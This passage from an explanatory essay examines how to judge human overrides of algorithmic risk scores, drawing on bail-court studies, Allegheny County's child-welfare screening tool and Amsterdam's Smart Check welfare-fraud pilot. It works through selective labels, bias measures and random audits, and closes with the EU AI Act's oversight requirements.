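A subtler limitation is that contraction tests the model together with the lenient judge. The 100 people whom that judge detained stay detained, even if the model rates some of them as safe. Suppose the 200 defendants the model ranks as riskiest, out of all 1,000, include only 70 of those 100. The judge released the other 130, and suppose 50 of them failed. Detaining the model's 200 would then leave 100 known failures, plus up to 30 more among the people whom the judge detained and the model would release. The model alone would therefore have 100 to 130 failures, and at 130 it would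 be no better than the stricter judges.

### Comparing judges with the score at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' overrides improve on the score. A judge can override a recommendation to detain because she thinks this defendant is safer than the score suggests, or because she thinks the court should release more people in general. Only the first reason involves a prediction that could be right or wrong.

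To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, they set the score's cut-off so that 90% of defendants fall below it. A judge who is more lenient than the original cut-off but agrees with the score about who is riskier will have the same failure rate as the score. A judge's disagreements with the score are useful if her failure rate is lower than the score's and harmful if it is higher.

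The judge's failure rate can be calculated from the records, but the score's can't, because judges jailed some of the people below the cut-off. It can be estimated, though, because cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of these people but releases a different share of them. In an invented example, 12% of those released fail when judges release 85% of the group, 12.5% fail when they release 90%, and 13% fail when they release 95%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimate that 13.5% would fail if everyone below the cut-off were released. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

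Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and 10% did better. On average, the failure rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the score at the same release rate. That average comes from their 2023 working paper. The abstract of the version published in 2025 repeats the 90% and 10% but not the 2.4 points.

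Most of these judges did worse than the score alone, even though they had seen the score before deciding.

#### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, so a court administrator couldn't have identified them from override rates. But judges who did well against the score in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

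Both groups also treated the facts used in the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. Of the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to race. The better judges were also less easily distracted. After weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants dropped by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such a case.

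Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably which judges are good. A court could use the study to decide what to teach its judges, but it would be unwise to use it to decide whom to promote.

#### When the line points the wrong way

The method extends a line from the failure rates at observed release rates to full release, which can mislead if lenient judges are also better at choosing whom to release. Suppose judges who release 80% of defendants see 15% of them fail, while more skilled judges who release 90% see 14% fail. The line reaches 13% at full release, or 130 failures among 1,000 defendants. But the skilled judges already saw 126 failures among the 900 they released, so only 4 of the 100 people they jailed would have failed. That is implausible for judges who are good at spotting risk. If 50 of the 100 would have failed, the true rate at full release is 17.6%. *Symmetry,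 presumptions, and the judges design* illustrates a related problem, using invented judges who are more accurate the more often they find people liable to show that studies comparing such judges can reach misleading conclusions.

This matters most for the study's most surprising claim, that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have failed if all had been released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those failed. These figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have failed, and so that the judges jailed safer people, on average, than they released.

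That would be odd, given that the judges detained 46% of the defendants with the highest scores and only 12% of the rest. It is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 14.7% runs up to 16.7%. At 16.7%, about 21% of the jailed defendants would have failed, which would make the judges better than random. The researchers also fitted a line that can bend, which gives 13.5%. At 13.5%, only about 2% of the jailed defendants would have failed, which is hard to believe.

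The claim that most judges did worse than the score is better supported, because it relies less on extending the line. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so few outcomes are missing for those defendants. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. But the claim does need some extrapolation. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues used none, assuming first that none of the jailed defendants would have failed and then that all of them would. The share of judges who did worse than the score could then be anything from 0% to 98%.

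#### Judges with other aims

Judges may override a score for reasons other than risk, such as the defendant's youth (an example from Guerdan and colleagues) or small children at home. A defendant's later failure doesn't prove such an override wrong. Judges may also distrust the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of scores in release decisions.

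The reply is partly legal. In this city, judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of failure, and they are told so explicitly. A judge who releases a parent for the children's sake isn't following the law, though she may be kind.

Judges may ignore that rule, so the researchers also repeated the analysis within groups of defendants. If a judge is lenient with young people, comparing her with the score only on young defendants removes most of the effect of that preference. The results were similar when defendants were grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score. The less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who beat the score on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too. These results rule out the most obvious other aims, but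 not aims that depend on facts missing from the data, such as whether a defendant has children.

#### Arrests as a proxy for crime

An arrest is a proxy for a crime. If two defendants each steal a bicycle while on release, and police patrol only one of their neighbourhoods, the records will probably show only one arrest. A score built from such records will rate people from the heavily policed neighbourhood as riskier, and later arrests will seem to confirm that rating. A judge who ignores the neighbourhood difference will look less accurate than the score, even if she is better at predicting crime.

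Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which don't depend on where police patrol. The same was true when they counted only violent crime and when they weighted each failure by its estimated cost to society. So the proxy probably doesn't explain why judges did worse overall. Missed court dates are also a proxy, because the court may want to know who is fleeing, but the records include people who mixed up the date.

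### Recommendations that change the decision

Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them, even if they learn nothing from it. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect criticism, and being able to point to a recommendation helps.

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, but introduced explicit recommendations only in June 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares decisions before and after that change for defendants on either side of a score cut-off. Recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

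An effect of that size can greatly change an override rate. Suppose judges are lenient in 50% of marginal cases before the court starts recommending leniency, and in 67.5% afterwards, an increase of 35%. Judges would appear to disagree with the score in 32.5% of these cases instead of 50%, although the score is exactly as accurate as before. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate similarly fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, probably more than the small difference in risk would justify.

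### A trial that hid the score at random

Researchers can also hide a score at random, as they did with the blood-pressure alerts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turned these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without payment. The researchers computed the recommendation for all 1,891 cases in the analysis but showed it to the judge in a random half.

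| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Recommendation was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Compared with the group in which the score was hidden, showing the recommendation brought the judge into line with it in only about one more case in eighteen. Most of the agreement and disagreement would have occurred anyway. Without that comparison, a reader could mistake the 24.5% for the judge's considered response to the recommendations.

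#### Measuring a difference without measuring either side

The trial has missing outcomes too. If a defendant gets cash bail, nobody learns what would have happened with a signature bond. Randomisation still makes it possible to calculate how much the score changes the number of errors, though not the total number of errors.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. With the score hidden, the judge gives 750 a signature bond, of whom 150 fail and 600 don't. With the score shown, the judge gives 770 a signature bond, of whom 155 fail and 615 don't. The judge therefore makes 5 more mistakes of leniency when the score is shown. Because defendants are assigned at random, each group has about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. With the score shown, 15 more of them get one, so about 15 fewer get cash bail unnecessarily. Overall, showing the score prevents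 about 10 errors.

The calculation works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would give a wrong result if a judge told a defendant about a high score and frightened him into turning up in court.

In the real trial, showing the judge the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to the judge's errors and did not clearly improve the judge's choice of which recommendations to override. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the wider research, similarly concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The effect Albright found is larger, but it applies to marginal cases, where a small influence can change the outcome.

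#### What if the court had simply followed the score?

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so the score's errors can only be narrowed to a range. That range is fairly small because the score was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed. In the cases where the score was hidden from the judge, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of those, the judge granted a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. Only the other 89, or 9.4% of all cases with the score hidden, are uncertain.

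*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that having two groups narrows the range further. Suppose the score would release 640 people in each group of 1,000. In one group, the judge releases 550 of them, of whom 100 fail and 450 don't. In the other, the judge releases 570, of whom 90 fail and 480 don't. Apart from chance differences, the two sets of 640 are alike, so at least 100 of them would fail and at least 480 wouldn't. That leaves 60 people in doubt, compared with 70 using the second group alone and 90 using the first. Using both groups therefore improves on contraction, which relies only on the most lenient decision-maker.

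Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. Whether that makes the score worse than the judge depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a missed court date or a new violent offence. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they clearly favour the judge if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent offence. The data do not clearly favour the score at any weighting. Meta's language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge and made more errors.

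This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a score. The studies cover different courts and scores, but they also make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that the score and the judge released the same number of people. In Dane County, the score-based recommendation was cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and the judge imposed it on 25%. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the score ranks defendants just as well as the judge does. The trial is therefore good evidence that the county's recommendations were too harsh, which the county could have fixed by raising the cut-off and keeping the score. It is only weak evidence that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

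The figures are also provisional. They cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

### Managers who overrule a job test

Employers have the same problem of missing outcomes, because they never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule a job test. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the study, managers who did so more often ended up with worse hires overall. Judging managers by all their hires avoids having to judge each override. If managers mostly overruled the test because they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired better people.

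The comparison is fair only if the managers choose from similar applicants. A manager in a town with few good candidates may have to hire people with low test results, and will then have both more overrides and worse hires, however good her judgement is. Bail courts largely avoid this problem because they assign defendants to judges almost at random, and there the frequency of overrides didn't distinguish good judges from bad ones. An employer who wants to use override rates to identify poor managers should first check that the pattern holds among managers with similar applicants.

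## Child protection: screeners shown miscalculated scores

A judge's override of a risk score is hard to assess because nobody can be sure the score was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced scores that were definitely wrong, and researchers could later calculate what they should have been.

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, which it calls referrals. State law requires the county to investigate some of them, such as those about physical or sexual abuse. For others, including neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped screeners by giving each referral a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The developers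 built the model from nearly 77,000 past referrals and about 800 facts from government records, such as earlier referrals of the same family.

If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, it preselects no investigation. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and decides. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. Unlike a radiologist who has looked at the AI's finding first, investigators reach their conclusions without ever seeing the score.

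The first version, in which the fault occurred, predicted both removal and further referrals, and showed the highest score that either prediction gave for any child in the referral. If a child's removal score was at least 18, the software labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. The county replaced this version in December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019).

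### An accidental experiment

When the tool looked up certain facts about a family, the database wrongly returned zeros. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions up to December 2017. They excluded referrals that the county had to investigate and those linked to ongoing investigations, which left 11,802 referrals.

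| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Before the tool, would have deserved the mandatory label | 58% |
| With the tool, deserved the label | 71% |
| With the tool, displayed the label | 66% |
| With the tool, displayed the label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners therefore overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw, and 43% of those that a correct calculation would not have produced.

Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Since the investigators hadn't seen the scores, this is good evidence that the screeners chose well, though it covers only the families the screeners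 sent for investigation.

### How much an override reveals

The difference between 34% and 43% is too small for a single override to be strong evidence that a label was miscalculated. Suppose one in five mandatory labels was miscalculated. Of every 1,000 labels, screeners would override 86 of the 200 miscalculated ones and, to reach 34% overall, 254 of the 800 correct ones. Only 25% of the overridden labels would be miscalculated, compared with 20% of all labels. The gap between the detection rate and the false-rejection rate would be 11 percentage points, smaller than the tired reviewers' 15 points in the first example.

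The 254 overrides of correctly calculated labels weren't necessarily mistakes. A score can be calculated correctly from the records and still be wrong about the family, or the caller may have described something harmless. The study tests whether screeners still make good decisions when scores are miscalculated, but not whether they can tell when the model's prediction is wrong.

Screeners didn't have to notice that a score was wrong to investigate more of the families whose score was too low. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the facts that the tool had turned into zeros were still correct, so even a screener who never looked at the score would have investigated more of these families. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever the display showed, even when the removal score was more than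 12 points too low. But they can't have ignored the tool altogether, because after it was introduced they began to investigate more high-scoring referrals and fewer low-scoring ones, although the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%.

Missing data may be the easiest error for a reviewer to catch, provided the reviewer can see the data. But a reviewer who looks up an old conviction won't learn from it that the model gives the conviction too much weight. The screeners had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

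The recalculated scores have a weakness too. Some differed from the displayed ones because information about the family, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator, had changed in the meantime. An investigation can produce such information, so a recalculated score might be higher partly because a screener had sent an investigator. The researchers expected these changes to matter much less than the fault.

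Override rates can also understate how often screeners disagree with the tool. In interviews that Allegheny County DHS cites, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work that overriding it required.

If nobody considered a score, a decision that departs from it isn't evidence that the score was wrong. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. The caseworkers disregarded all but very high or very low scores. They explained disagreements with the scores by saying that the algorithm overemphasised the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed a decision to match the score.

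### Removal from home as the right answer

The recalculated scores show what the tool should have displayed, but not whether its predictions were good, which depends on what it should predict. Removing a child from home is a human decision, so even a perfect model of removals would only predict what caseworkers and judges will do, including their mistakes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) reports that the county chose removal because it is serious and depends less on one person's quirks than milder measures do. The county dropped the prediction of further referrals because people can report a family repeatedly when there is no serious abuse.

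Screeners concentrate on whether a child is safe now, as *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out, while the tool predicts two years ahead. Guerdan and colleagues report that social workers have overridden the tool partly for this reason, and warn that an evaluation based on removals can make such overrides look like too little reliance on the tool.

Suppose a screener overrides 100 low scores and sends investigators, who find 30 children in danger. They remove 5 and make the other 25 safe at home, for example by getting a parent into treatment for addiction. If an override counts as correct only when the child is removed, 95 of the 100 were wrong, but if it counts as correct whenever the child was in danger, 70 were.

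Screeners can seem to rely on the tool too much for the same reason. Suppose a screener follows the tool's high scores for 100 children, and investigators find 60 of them in danger. They remove 20 and make the other 40 safe at home. If only removals count as correct, the screener wrongly trusted the tool 80 times, even though only 40 of the children were not in danger. The 40 made safe at home are counted as false alarms, like patients whom doctors treat in time after a sepsis alert.

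A score's description can differ from what the model predicts. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", but the model was built to predict removal. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that officials in a Latin American country presented a child-welfare model's output as a child's risk of vulnerability, although the model predicted entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families. The auditors found that the developers chose this target because it was the easiest of five candidates to predict, not because it was the closest to a violation of children's rights. A high accuracy figure for such a model is therefore partly a result of choosing a target that is easy to predict.

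### Learning from decisions on which experts agree

Screeners' decisions contain information about dangers that don't lead to removal, but each decision is one person's opinion. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using only the decisions on which experts would agree. Since just one screener handles each call, their agreement has to be inferred. The fuller 2021 version of the method does this in five steps:

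1. Train a model to predict the screener's decision from the family's records.
2. Pick out the cases in which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. If the model is calibrated, screeners really did decide that way in at least 95% of such cases.
3. Check that the prediction reflects many screeners. One who works nights might handle nearly all the calls of a certain kind, and would then only be agreeing with herself. The researchers calculate how much each prediction would shift if the model gave one screener's decisions slightly more weight. They discard cases in which a few screeners have most of the influence, or in which too many pull the other way. (If nobody's decisions would shift the prediction noticeably, the case stays in.)
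4. In the remaining cases, treat the screener's decision as the right answer. In all others, use the recorded outcome, which is whether the child was removed.
5. Train the final model on this mixture of answers.

For example, if nearly all screeners investigate when a parent has a certain history of drug abuse, the final model learns to rate these families as high-risk, even if few of the children are removed.

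Learning from agreement can also help with selective labels. If every screener dismisses a certain kind of call, those calls are never investigated, and no one learns what would have happened. The method uses the screeners' shared decision in place of the missing outcome. Contraction, the method from the bail courts, can't help here because it needs some decision-makers to be more lenient than others. In the 2018 study of Allegheny County, learning from agreement made little difference to this problem because there were few calls that screeners were almost certain to dismiss.

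The 2021 study tested the method on 46,544 referrals from 2010 to 2014. It compared the quarter of investigated referrals that each model rated riskiest. The model trained on the mixture predicted removals about as well as a model trained on removals alone, and its riskiest quarter included more cases in which investigators confirmed the allegation or offered the family services. This suggests that the screeners knew something that the removal records didn't capture. But child-protection staff also decide whether to confirm an allegation or offer services, and they may share the screeners' blind spots.

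These referrals came from before the county had the tool. Once screeners see scores, they may agree with each other only because they are all following the same score.

#### When experts share a bias

The main danger is that experts may agree because they share a prejudice. Their decisions alone can't show whether agreement comes from knowledge or bias. The researchers explored this with real vital signs from emergency patients and simulated decisions about who needed priority. They measured performance by AUROC, as the sepsis studies did:

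| Simulated bias | Trained on outcomes only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handles the first two biases because it excludes decisions that are less than 95% predictable. It reproduces a bias only if nearly every expert acts on it nearly every time, and in that case few dissenting decisions remain that could reveal the bias.

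The researchers suggest treating it as a warning sign if adding the experts' decisions changes how often the model selects people from each group. In the worst simulation, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other cases. In Allegheny County, among the quarter of referrals rated riskiest, 48.8% involved a Black child under the removal model and 50.0% under the mixture, a difference small enough to be chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because adding screeners' decisions to removals won't change the model's selections much if both are biased in the same way.

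### Racial disparities

Screeners can also counteract disparities in a model's output. Cheng and colleagues reached this conclusion about Allegheny County in 2022, and soon repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county. The new version, by Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, compares screeners' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if the score alone had decided:

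| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because following the score alone would have meant investigating 58% of all children, while the screeners sent investigators to about 47%. But this difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the gap would still have been 11.7 points if only the children with a mandatory label, 26% of the total, had been investigated.

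The smaller gap doesn't show that the screeners were more accurate than the score alone. Judged by later removals, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children in the original analysis and the screeners for 46.5%. The corrected data reversed the order, with the score alone right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. The team concluded that it could no longer say which was more accurate. Later removals are a poor measure of accuracy anyway, because a county that investigated nobody would look accurate if few children were later removed.

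Allegheny County DHS argues that the tool itself reduces disparities. It cites a study in which the gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. The tool could reduce disparities even if screeners also correct it, because the cited study compares screeners' decisions with and without the score, while the study of those corrections compares screeners' decisions with those the score alone would produce. In Stapleton and colleagues' data, however, the overall gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after.

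### Newer evaluations

The county still uses the tool, and its web page lists evaluations from 2018 and 2019. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a later one by Stanford researchers, with data up to March 2021. After the tool was introduced, the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%. Most of the fall probably had another cause, because the share also fell by 18.4% among referrals that the county had to investigate, where the tool played no part. The fall is therefore weak evidence that screeners were choosing the wrong families.

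Removals after an investigation also became less common, which the county presents as a sign of better screening. But it's hard to judge the tool by this measure, because either a rise or a fall could count as good news. Removals per investigation should rise if the tool steers investigators towards children who are likely to be removed, but fall if the investigations then keep more children safe at home.

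Newer research on similar tools comes from other counties. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Researchers in Larimer County, Colorado, also measured whether children went to hospital with injuries, an outcome that child-protection staff don't decide. In their randomised trial, the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in such hospital stays by 56%, according to Allegheny County DHS. Hospital records include children whom nobody investigated, so they avoid the problem of selective labels. But they also include ordinary accidents and miss neglect that leaves no injury.

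## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam and the European rules on monitoring

Welfare offices have no equivalent of the hospital records that researchers in Larimer County used to check a child-protection tool. If an applicant hides savings and no official investigates, the city's files list the application as correct. Amsterdam faced this problem when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate.

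When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to do the caseworker's initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

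The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. If the score was above 0.56, the model flagged the application as "investigation-worthy". An enforcement employee then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government database. The enforcement employee was the reviewer and could override the flag. A second employee carried out the investigation, and a third decided on the benefit.

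### Past investigations as the right answers

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out.

That difference can make a model's scores far too high. If half of the training cases deserve an investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, only slightly better than even. If just 7% of new applications deserve one, and the two groups differ only in that share, an applicant with the same facts has about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. With a threshold of 0.56, the city would then investigate applicants even if their chance of deserving it was only about 9%.

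The city admitted that the labels were also partly a matter of opinion. An application labeled "investigation-worthy" isn't necessarily fraudulent, since an investigation can end with a request to correct some paperwork. If caseworkers had been too quick to apply the label to immigrants, the model would have learned to do the same.

### Four ways to measure the bias

Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, and decided which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

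| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't deserve an investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants in the third row and against non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants deserved an investigation, so these were probably a preselected group rather than ordinary applicants.

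The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical because it requires verdicts only on the people the model flagged. The measure in the fourth row also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound. The city counted an unflagged application as sound if caseworkers saw no need to investigate it either, so when the model and the caseworkers both missed an error, the model's decision counted as correct.

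Even the city's preferred measure depends on who judges the flags. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, and investigators confirmed 354 of those flags, according to the city's records. If 30 of those confirmations were mistakes, the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would be 20.7% instead of 17.7%. Investigators who wrongly confirmed flags out of prejudice would therefore make a prejudiced model look fairer.

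By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western applicants, 400 of them investigation-worthy, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 600 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 400 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 600 as 0.83, both groups have 500 investigation-worthy cases. The remaining Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, so each group still adds up to 1,000. The model can then no longer learn from the data that non-Western applicants are riskier, whether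 that difference is real or comes from prejudice.

After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the bias against full-time parents also grew. If two groups differ in the share of members who deserve an investigation, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates this tradeoff when it argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

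### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs, according to Lighthouse Reports. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. In the earlier tests, the original model had shown the opposite biases.

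The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and was inconclusive on bias. The two accounts can't both be right about false positives if they use the same baseline, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports' account is more credible because the newsroom published its data and code, although the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis for the journalists.

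Sources disagree on whether the pilot compared the model directly with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register supports Lighthouse's account, though staff could still refer an application that the model hadn't flagged. If that account is right, the city compared the model's results in 2023 with caseworkers' results on other applications. A change in the applicants, or in how strictly staff judged the flags, could then look like a difference between the model and the caseworkers.

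The pilot was also small, so some of the apparent reversal could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. That is 22% more women than men, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% fewer to 62% more. Such a result could fairly be called inconclusive.

The project team wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

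The city's caution was reasonable, since a needless investigation can delay money that someone needs for food. But the city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, even though its own analysis had found their choices biased and they would have failed the same test.

### Investigating people at random

More testing of the same kind wouldn't have shown how much fraud the model missed. This is the selective-labels problem again, and here it can make the same group look more or less risky depending on the counting method.

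Suppose two groups are equally risky, with each submitting 5,000 applications, of which 150 (3%) are incorrect. In the first group, caseworkers refer anyone with a small irregularity, so they investigate 1,000 people and find 60 incorrect applications. In the second, they act only on strong suspicions, so they investigate 200 people and find 40. The first group looks riskier by the number of confirmed cases (60 against 40), but the second looks riskier by the success rate of investigations (20% against 6%). A model trained only on investigated cases, as Smart Check was, could learn to treat the second group as more suspicious.

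A random sample solves this because the city chooses whom to investigate regardless of suspicion. Suppose a model flags 700 of 10,000 applications, and investigators find that 140 of those are incorrect. The city then investigates a random 500 of the other 9,300 and finds that 10, or 2%, are incorrect. At that rate the model missed about 186 incorrect applications, so it caught 140 of about 326, or 43%. Without the sample, the city would know only that 20% of the model's flags were right. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 29% to 58%.

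Gaining this knowledge burdens the people in the sample. In the example, the audit investigates 490 people who have done nothing wrong and whom the city had no reason to suspect. The model's flags already lead to 560 needless investigations, so the audit nearly doubles the total. However, random selection gives everyone the same chance of being investigated, which no risk score does. Until 2007, Amsterdam went much further, with a policy of visiting every applicant at home.

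A city could reduce the burden by having experts reread a random sample of closed files, as they did with flagged applications before the pilot. The experts would miss anything that only a bank statement or a visit could reveal. If the city wants to know only whether the model or its caseworkers judge applications better, it can have both judge the same ones and investigate only those on which they disagree. Errors that both make don't affect this comparison, but the city wouldn't learn how much fraud they both miss.

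Random investigations are better suited to auditing a model than to training one. Smart Check's training data had about 1,700 investigation-worthy cases. The council that advised Amsterdam on behalf of benefit recipients estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, finding 1,700 fraudulent applications would take about 57,000 random investigations, while only about 35,000 people in Amsterdam receive welfare.

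### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits. A system like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it, and Amsterdam was both.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

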